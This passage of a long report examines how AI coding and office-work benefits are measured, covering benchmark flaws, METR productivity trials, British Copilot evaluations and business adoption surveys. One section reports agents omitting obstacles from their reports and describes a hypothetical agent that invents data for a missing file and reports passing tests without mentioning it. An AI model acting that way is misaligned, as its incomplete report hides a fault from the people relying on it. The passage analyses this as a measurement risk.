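3. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the fault. Here, such a test would try a username ending in a line break and expect Django to reject it.
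4. The grader also runs tests that passed all along, to make sure that the change has not broken anything else.
5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw was a test that required details the issue had not mentioned. One group of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for fixes the issue had not asked for. One issue described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two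 others.

The second reason is that models had seen some of the problems in training. When a tester gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of the Django username problem, the model reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from Django's history.

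The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix can produce what an unfair test requires. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, were faulty, so a model that had not seen the fixes would have struggled to score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent for the error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

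OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, so a buyer could not tell whether a score was too low or too high. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies choose tools by such scores. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

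Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench Verified would have shown a buyer how well models did only one kind of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the benchmark consisted mainly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

### What a maintainer would merge

A change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. In March, METR (2026) reported that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects would have refused about half of the model-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Some of the refused changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the fault.

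That estimate accounts for disagreement among maintainers. They accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, so METR treated 68 percent as the best a model could be expected to do. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

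Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires creating one function for printing warnings and using it throughout a project. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that checks what the program prints cannot detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of this warning will be saved.

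In FrontierCode, maintainers write the requirements for tasks from their own projects and mark some of them as "blockers". A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many requirements it meets and how important they are. Ordinary tests check some requirements, and a language model judges others, such as readability. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault.

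Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version of FrontierCode, with larger changes and more attention to thoroughness. If an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on the previous version. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent, which widened the gap between the two models from about 10 points to 28. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

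The share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1 percent and could be much higher, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points for style. The 49.1 percent score is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from learning them, outsiders can't check them as OpenAI's engineers checked SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the previous version of the benchmark, rates it "Not enough info".

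### METR's trial of 2025

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, who has to explain the task to the model and check the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how long programmers took to complete tasks. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task, so developers could not save the easy tasks for the AI.

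Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

Recordings of the developers' screens showed that when they used AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that a model could add little to what they knew, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

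Critics can object that 16 people is a small sample and that the margin of error was wide, from 2 to 39 percent slower. The developers timed themselves. Fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, although those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date.

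The developers' mistaken belief is harder to dismiss than the slowdown, and METR (2025) called it a much more robust lesson. Programmers are generally thought to be good judges of what a model gives them. These developers probably knew whether their code worked, but they did not know whether the model had saved them time, which an employer paying for it would want to know.

### Later measurements of speed

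METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers enthusiastic about AI refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

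Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving.

Real developers probably held back less than that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

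People who report on their own work give much larger figures. In a May survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also believed that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value, but its results are a reason to treat the survey estimates with some caution. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

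The newest experiment avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who happened to receive Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures progress from one model to the next. The task also suits a language model unusually well, because the agent can time the program after each change and immediately see whether it helped.

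METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic, from August to October, using internal performance data, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. This comes closer to measuring finished work than timing tasks does, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it relies on benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

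These results make it likely that current models save many programmers time, even though the models of early 2025 slowed some experts down. The results don't support a single estimate of how much time current models save.

### Obstacles that the agent leaves out

A programmer running several agents at once relies on their reports, which can be incomplete, whereas one who accepts suggested lines one at a time sees everything the model does. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 release announcement, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, but that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

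Suppose a programmer asks an agent to write software that imports a supplier's price list, but the sample file is missing. The agent guesses the format, makes up data, writes tests that use it, and reports that all the tests pass. The report is accurate, but the software has never read a real price list. Reading the code may not reveal the problem, because the code could correctly handle a format that the supplier doesn't use. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the programmer could have supplied it in a minute.

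This weakens two of programming's initial advantages. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and here the agent based the tests on the same wrong guess as the code. The programmer can undo the change, but has no reason to until the first real price list arrives. A record of the agent's commands would show that it looked for the file and didn't find it, but someone would have to read that record even when the agent's report sounded complete.

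### Whether faster coding means more finished software

Several field studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed in 2025 found that AI raised programmers' output by 14 to 51 percent. The studies measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. These counts can all rise without more useful work getting done, since a model may write ten lines where a person would write four, and a programmer can split one change into three.

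Shore (2026), who advises software teams, argues in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* that no objective measure of development speed exists. Features and bugs vary too much in size for counting them to measure speed, and estimates of how long they should take are notoriously inaccurate. Shore defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends. By that definition, a team that quickly finishes a feature nobody uses has produced no value.

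Writing code much faster can produce only a modest gain overall. Suppose a programmer spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If a model triples the speed of the writing, the same work takes 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of a week, so the programmer finishes 1.5 times as much. If checking the model's code takes another sixth of a week, the programmer finishes only 1.2 times as much. This may partly explain why METR's respondents claimed to work three times as fast but to produce less than three times the value.

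The recordings from 2025 already showed developers spending less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Agents have since taken over more of the writing, and developers in METR's second trial found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Some chose different tasks once they had agents, and some said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of documentation and tests, depended on whether they could use AI. A comparison of hours per task does not measure these differences.

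Planning has become more important as well. Even Cognition, which sells a coding agent, says that agents still struggle to work out what a user intends, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Someone who knows the project has to supply these things, either in the instructions or in review. The developers in the 2025 trial had that knowledge after five years on their projects. A newcomer who asks an agent for the same change gets code that runs and passes its tests, but may not know the project well enough to see why its maintainers would reject it.

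## How organisations find out which office tasks a model does reliably

Programmers can run a project's tests to see whether a model's change works, but most office work has no similar test. Somebody has to read a meeting summary or a draft letter to know whether it is good. An employer with thousands of staff therefore needs another way to learn which tasks a model does well. Several British government departments have published detailed evaluations of their trials, including unflattering results, so readers can compare their methods.

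### Twenty-six minutes a day

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 British government organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. In a statement to the UK Parliament (2025), a minister called the methodology "robust".

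The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial, in which 7,115 people estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day. They chose from ranges that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the highest as 60 minutes, and averaged the results.

The people who replied probably used Copilot more than their colleagues did. Only 2 percent of them had not used it, while usage records show that about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If the respondents guessed their time savings correctly but everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average saving for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

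The guesses may also be wrong, as the programmers' guesses were in METR's 2025 trial. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* describes another British trial, which tested coding assistants. The trial's report warned that people might have counted the same saving under two tasks or been optimistic.

The Copilot survey is better evidence that staff liked the tool. About 82 percent said they would not want to go back to working without it. But the Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved, and the survey did not measure whether their work improved.

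### Diaries and observed tasks

One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, looked more closely at how its staff used Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers the department's 1,000 licences, about 70 percent of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For a week, 300 people kept diaries of what they used Copilot for, recording 1,424 uses in all. For each task, they noted how long it took, how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence.

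Analysts used the last two answers to correct the time savings. If someone discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted all the time spent as a loss. Generating images appeared to save an hour and a half each time, but after this correction it lost half an hour. The saving on presentations fell from 0.8 hours to nothing.

The correction is harsh because it treats every new task as worthless. The saving on editing documents fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, almost entirely because people were editing documents they would not otherwise have edited, and the editing may have improved some of them. But an uncorrected figure would include time saved on work that nobody would have done without Copilot.

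The researchers then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Some analysed an invented spreadsheet and presented the results on a slide. The others summarised two reports and wrote a short email about them. A second researcher, who did not know which people had used Copilot, marked their work out of five. The table compares these sessions with the corrected diary figures, converted to minutes.

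| Task | Saving in diaries | Observed time, with and without Copilot | Accuracy, with and without | Quality, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 48 min | 12:37 and 41:34 | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing emails | 12 min | 7:30 and 7:43 | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Spreadsheet analysis | 36 min | 25:01 and 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentation slides | none | 10:47 and 18:30 | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
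| Meeting summaries | 42 min | not observed | not observed | not observed |

Copilot did well on report summaries by both methods. The diaries also recorded time savings on data analysis, but in the observed sessions people using Copilot were slower and made more mistakes. On slides they were nearly eight minutes faster, but their results were much less accurate. The diaries recorded a 12-minute saving on emails, which is longer than any group's average time for writing the whole email in the test, with or without Copilot. The department nevertheless thought both methods showed that Copilot saved very little time on emails.

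Meeting summaries were the most common use in the diaries, but the researchers could not find a practical way to include them in the sessions. The 42-minute figure therefore depends entirely on people's estimates of how long they would have spent taking notes.

The observed tasks suggest encouraging staff to use Copilot for report summaries and discouraging it for spreadsheets, whereas a manager who knew only the 26-minute average might have encouraged it for everything. But the evidence is weak, because only two or three people did each task in each group. The 41 minutes for an unaided summary comes from two people, and one slow reader could account for much of the gap. The department treats these results as a supplement to the diaries. Still, they show that a test can reveal poor accuracy that a survey about time would miss, and repeating the tasks with 50 people would have cost little.

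Usage records provide another check. Licence holders at the department averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to match the cross-government average for time saved. The evaluation found no robust evidence that saving time had made the department more productive, although it had collected little data on this.

### Comparing users with non-users

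A third study, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks".

The 19-minute and 26-minute figures may not measure the same thing. The evaluation reports savings of 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails. These add up to 51 minutes, so 19 cannot be the daily total unless Copilot made other tasks slower. It may be an average per task.

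The comparison is an improvement because it does not ask users to imagine a day without Copilot, but both groups still reported on themselves. Licences went to people who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them, and no one had measured their work beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before they received Copilot.

These evaluations are slow to appear. The Department for Work and Pensions published its results in January 2026, ten months after its trial ended. The Department for Business and Trade published the *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of another AI assistant, in September, about eighteen months after that trial ended. Both describe tools from 2024 and early 2025, and models have since become much stronger, so Copilot's poor spreadsheet results could easily be out of date.

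Meanwhile, organisations have to decide whether to adopt language models. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the health service is extending Copilot to half a million people after a trial with 30,000 reported an average saving of 43 minutes a day. Even if that average is accurate, a ward manager can't use it to decide whether to trust Copilot with a staff rota.

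### The Australian summary test

An earlier trial in Australia measured quality instead of time. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B model for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial services regulator, by having it summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to an account quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, ten of the regulator's staff summarised the same documents from similar instructions.

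Five other employees marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the model's scored 35. The assessors thought the model's summaries might create more work, because somebody would have to check the facts or go back to the original.

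The scores for separate criteria are more useful than the totals. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model scored 10 out of 15 for coherence, close to the humans' 12, but only 5 for identifying recommendations about conflicts of interest. A reader who judged the summaries by how well they read would have thought the model nearly as good as the staff, even though it often missed the recommendations the regulator needed.

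The Australian test is now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 2 is long out of date and the team spent only one week adjusting the model and its instructions. Three of the five assessors also said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, so the marking was not fully blind. The result is compatible with the British sessions, in which Copilot users wrote the better summaries. Those users had a later product and could correct its output before handing it in, while the Australian test marked the model's work alone. The Australian method is still good, because it used real documents and criteria taken from the job, and compared the model's summaries with what staff would otherwise have produced.

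### A procedure for testing a task

No trial described above did everything it should have, but together they suggest a procedure that an office could follow in a few weeks:

1. List the tasks, and describe each one narrowly. "Summarise a consultation response on one page for the policy team" is specific enough to test, but "summarising" is not.
2. Define an acceptable result before anyone sees the model's output. For a consultation response, the summary might have to include every recommendation and attribute no view to the wrong organisation.
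3. Compare the results blind with current practice. Staff make mistakes too, and the unaided report summaries in the British sessions averaged only 2.5 out of 5 for accuracy.
4. Count all the time, including writing instructions, checking, making repairs, and producing drafts that nobody uses.
5. Run the model several times on each document, because it may give a different answer each time. If it fails on one attempt in five with every document, a second attempt may help. If it always fails on the same fifth of the documents, staff can learn to keep those for themselves.
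6. Record serious errors separately. An average score can hide a single mistake that costs more than all the time saved.
7. Keep the documents and the marking scheme, and repeat the test when the model changes. Microsoft added new functions to Copilot during the three months of the cross-government trial.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure. Suppose one summary in 200 contains a serious error. A trial of 50 summaries would have about a 78 percent chance (0.995⁵⁰) of finding none. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 200, an office would need to check about 600 summaries and find no serious errors. Few trials of a single task are that large, so the office has to keep recording errors after it starts using the model.

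### Working out the time saved

Once an office has these measurements, it can estimate the average time saved per item:

time saved = *U* − *P* − *C* − (*e* × *R*)

*U* is the usual time without the model, *P* is the time spent prompting it (giving it instructions), and *C* is the time spent checking. *e* is the share of outputs in which the checker finds an error, and *R* is the average time to repair one.

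The following numbers are invented. A consultation summary usually takes 40 minutes. With a model, an official spends 3 minutes on the prompt and 10 on checking, and finds an error in one summary out of five, which takes 15 minutes to repair:

40 − 3 − 10 − (0.2 × 15) = 24 minutes saved

The checker will miss some errors. Suppose it misses a serious one in one summary out of 200, and each leads to 20 hours (1,200 minutes) of corrections, apologies and repeated work. The expected loss is 0.005 × 1,200 = 6 minutes per summary, which reduces the saving to 18 minutes. If officials writing their own summaries make equally serious errors at the same rate, the office should not subtract these 6 minutes, because it would lose them anyway.

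Now suppose that the official gets used to the model and only skims its summaries. Checking takes 2 minutes instead of 10, and the official finds an error in only one summary out of 20. The time saved appears to rise:

40 − 3 − 2 − (0.05 × 15) = 34.25 minutes saved

But more serious errors now reach the reader. If this happens in 3 summaries out of 100, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,200 = 36 minutes per summary, which leaves the office nearly 2 minutes worse off on each one. A diary or survey would still show an improvement, because the official finishes sooner and the time is lost later, often by someone else.

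The TAUM-AVIATION figures included the cost of revision, but most of the Copilot figures include checking only if people remembered to count it. None of the Copilot figures includes the cost of errors that nobody noticed.

### Whether people check

An office that tells staff to check carefully cannot assume that they will. Kenneth Church, who with Hovy had worked out the criteria for good niches, saw this in a class on language processing in autumn 2023. After considerable discussion of how chatbots make things up, he asked master's students to use chatbots and web search for a set of short essays (Church, 2024, *Emerging trends*).

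One question asked for research papers on methods for finding similar items in a large collection. Several students listed the same survey article, which did not exist. Its two named authors were real researchers, but Church could find nothing they had written together. The link led to a paper by other people on a different topic, so the students could have discovered the problem in seconds by following it.

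ChatGPT had done very well on other parts of the assignment. It explained sports metaphors such as "drop the ball", which Church had expected to be hard, and helped students find documentation and write a program. But Church rated it "amazingly bad" at references, quotations and perspective. A student who had just received several excellent answers had little reason to expect the next to be invented, and the invented answers were as well written as the others.

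This evidence came from homework, not an experiment. Church does not say how many students checked their references, and the students had less to lose than an official briefing a minister. Chatbots have also become much better at finding real papers. But the students' behaviour is harder to dismiss than the chatbot's mistake, because they knew about the risk and could easily have checked. Church concluded that researchers should test people and models together to learn when users can trust the model and when they should step in.

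Britain's Department for Business and Trade found that officials using Copilot generally knew it could invent things and said they checked its work, but some admitted to checking less thoroughly when they did not plan to share the output. A trial should therefore measure how thoroughly people check during ordinary work. One way is to put a few known errors into the drafts and count how many the checkers find.

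A warning about a specific task would probably help more than a general one. A student can follow the instruction "Open every link before you cite it", but has to guess when the warning "chatbots sometimes make things up" applies. An office can write such specific instructions only after it has tested the tasks separately.

### Ten steps in a row

The calculations so far concern a single output that a person reads. An agent may carry out many steps before anyone looks. Suppose that one processes a supplier's invoice in ten steps, from reading the scan to scheduling the payment, and gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, so that failing at one makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all ten right is

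0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Four invoices in ten would contain a mistake. To get 95 percent of invoices entirely right, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time.

In practice the steps are often not independent. Five invoices in every hundred may have unreadable scans that make the agent fail at every step, while it handles the other 95 perfectly. Each step then succeeds 95 percent of the time, and so does the whole job. At the other extreme, each of the ten steps might fail on a different five invoices, so 50 of the hundred would go wrong. A 95 percent success rate per step is therefore compatible with anything from 50 to 95 percent for the whole job.

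An agent may also correct some of its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them before moving on, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 percent and, if the steps are independent, its success rate for the whole job rises to about 78 percent. But one mistake can also cause others. If the agent picks the wrong supplier at step two, it may then choose the wrong bank account and tax rate. These later mistakes don't reduce the share of perfect invoices, because this invoice had already failed, but they mean it takes more work to repair.

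An office that has tested the steps separately still needs to test the whole job on real invoices. It should also count how often the agent stops and refers an invoice to a clerk, because that delay costs much less than paying the wrong company.

### Who should look for the tasks

The procedure begins with a list of tasks. Evans noted that some firms send in engineers to write it. The opposite view is that the people doing the work know best where a model would help.

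*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey to compare British firms' management practices in 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. Firms with higher management scores were more likely to adopt AI, but no more likely to adopt robots or specialised software. Monitoring, which includes tracking performance and setting targets, was the practice that best predicted AI adoption. This may be because a firm that already knows how long a job takes can tell whether a model shortens it.

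Firms with several sites were more likely to adopt AI if they left decisions about product development to the sites, even after allowing for their management scores. Coyle and colleagues suggest that teams close to the work are better at recognising where AI can help, which fits what British businesses had told them in interviews.

That explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. It recorded whether a firm had adopted AI, not who had thought of the use or whether it worked. Local managers may adopt more tools simply because they need permission from fewer people. The sample also excluded the public sector, so the finding may not apply to government departments.

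The Copilot trials offer some further evidence that staff can find uses for themselves. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot. The department's training sessions made little difference until people had attended at least five hours. In interviews, users said they had learned by experimenting where Copilot could help in their own jobs, and that the formal sessions were too general. But people who already liked Copilot may have chosen to spend longer exploring it.

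Staff who find a use for a model are not necessarily good judges of how well it works, as the diary entries on spreadsheets suggest, so it seems sensible for the people doing the work to propose the tasks and for someone else to assess the results. Publishing those results inside the organisation could also help people who have not started using the model. The department interviewed six colleagues without licences, who were unsure what they would use Copilot for in their own roles and said that evidence of successful uses from the pilot would help them decide whether to adopt it.

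## Whether companies hold back because they see no use

National statistics offices have asked tens of thousands of firms why they hold back from AI, a question that six officials without Copilot licences are too few to answer. The surveys include firms that never adopted AI, which most of the earlier cases leave out. But they are easy to misread, because changing the wording of a question or who answers it can double the result.

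### British firms in 2023 and 2026

For *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms*, the Office for National Statistics surveyed firms with ten or more employees from November 2023 to March 2024. It found that 9 percent used AI. When asked about barriers to using it, 39 percent chose difficulty identifying activities or business use cases. The next most common answers were cost, at 21 percent, and lack of expertise, at 16 percent.

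This strongly supports the argument about clear uses, because firms gave the reason themselves and chose it almost twice as often as cost. Still, about six in ten did not choose it. Firms that planned to adopt AI within a year ranked the barriers differently, with expertise first, cost second and use cases third. That makes sense if firms discover they lack skills only once they have a task in mind. Difficulty finding a use would then keep firms from starting, and other problems would matter more later.

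The ONS followed some of these firms into 2024. Of those that had planned to adopt AI, 38 percent had done so, as had 27 percent of those with no such plan. Some firms that saw no use for AI in 2023 may therefore have found one within months. The comparison is rough because the later survey listed specific technologies, such as image processing, so some firms may have reported technologies they had not previously thought of as AI.

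*Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, published by ONS in July 2026, gives newer figures from a different survey. Among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026. Adopters used an average of 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4. Only 10 percent of adopters, or 3.5 percent of all firms of that size, used AI extensively. Forty-one percent of firms reported no barrier to adoption.

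The two surveys can't show whether firms now find it easier to identify uses for AI. The questionnaire that ONS (2026) sent out in June still offered "Difficulty identifying business use cases" as an answer, but it asked only about the previous three months. It also had a separate answer for firms that had not tried to use AI, which a firm that had never thought of a use could choose instead. The 39 percent in 2023 referred to reasons for not adopting AI, whereas the 41 percent in 2026 covers all firms, about a third of which had already adopted it. ONS's commentary on the 2026 answers discusses expertise and cost but not use cases.

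The figure of 1.6 technologies is also a poor measure of how many uses a firm has found. The questionnaire lists six technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counts all "text generation using Large Language Models" as one. A firm that uses a chatbot for one newsletter therefore gets the same count as a firm that uses it for contracts, customer letters and code. One ONS chart nonetheless labels firms with one technology "single use case". The question about extensive use is better, although each firm decides what "extensive" means. A question about purposes is of little help because the most common answer, at around 60 percent, was "improve business operations", which could describe almost any use.

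### American firms and a change of wording

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the US Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to the survey of businesses it runs every two weeks. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. Using these responses, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or finance. The figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms were more likely to use AI.

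According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of these firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or information technology. The survey covers 15 functions, according to Grundy and Breaux (2026) in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. Using AI in only three may not be shallow adoption, because more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and a firm that small may not have many more than three functions.

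Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports that measured adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7 to 9.6 percent. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure nearly doubled to about 18 percent within a few months.

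The new question raised reported use proportionally most in manufacturing, by 7.5 percentage points or 159 percent, which implies a rise from under 5 to about 12 percent. In professional services the increase was only 47 percent. A furniture factory that writes job advertisements with a chatbot would have answered "no" to the old question, because it doesn't use the chatbot to make furniture, while a consultancy that writes reports with one would probably have answered "yes" to both questions.

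Some firms had misunderstood the old question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services" and so thought the question did not apply to them. Ramp sells expense-management software and has an interest in AI adoption figures, but this explanation is the Bureau's. Use has grown slowly since the question changed. Grundy and Breaux put it at between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

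### Why surveys of executives give 78 percent

Other surveys from the same winter give much higher figures. The table lists the main American ones, most of which Allen compares.

| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Share of workers whose firms did so | 32% |
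| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who say they use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firms use language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of workers whose firms use any AI, according to executives | 78% |

Weighting by employment gives a firm with 1,000 workers a hundred times as much influence as one with ten. Suppose nine firms with ten workers each do not use AI, and one firm with 910 workers does. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it, even if only one of the 910 uses it personally. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce.

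Allen thinks differences in weighting and in the mix of firms probably explain most of the variation. That seems to give the 78 percent figure too much credit, because the Census Bureau's figure rises only from 18 to 32 percent with the same kind of weighting, which is still 46 percentage points lower.

British data suggest that much of the gap depends on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the executive surveys, which covered almost 6,000 firms in four countries. In Britain, 71 percent of firms said they used AI. ONS found only 35 percent some months later, although the executives chose from essentially the same list of technologies and both surveys give figures for firms with ten or more employees. Even among firms with 250 or more employees, the ONS figure was only 49 percent, so giving large firms more weight would probably not close the gap.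 ONS leaves out finance, where adoption is high, but finance is too small a part of the economy to explain a 36-point difference.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what their firms are doing, and they recruited most of them by telephone to confirm their identities. Allen notes that executives may feel some pressure to report that they use AI. Over two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for about an hour and a half a week on average. Someone who spends an hour a week with a chatbot may reasonably tick "text generation", while a colleague in accounts who fills in the government's form would not think to count that use.

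Yotzov and colleagues are more sceptical of the consulting firm McKinsey's figure of 88 percent. It comes from a paid internet survey, and they say it is unclear whether the respondents were really executives. They cite research in which impostors made up more than 80 percent of some paid online samples. Readers can't tell whether McKinsey's sample was as bad.

### What "not applicable" means

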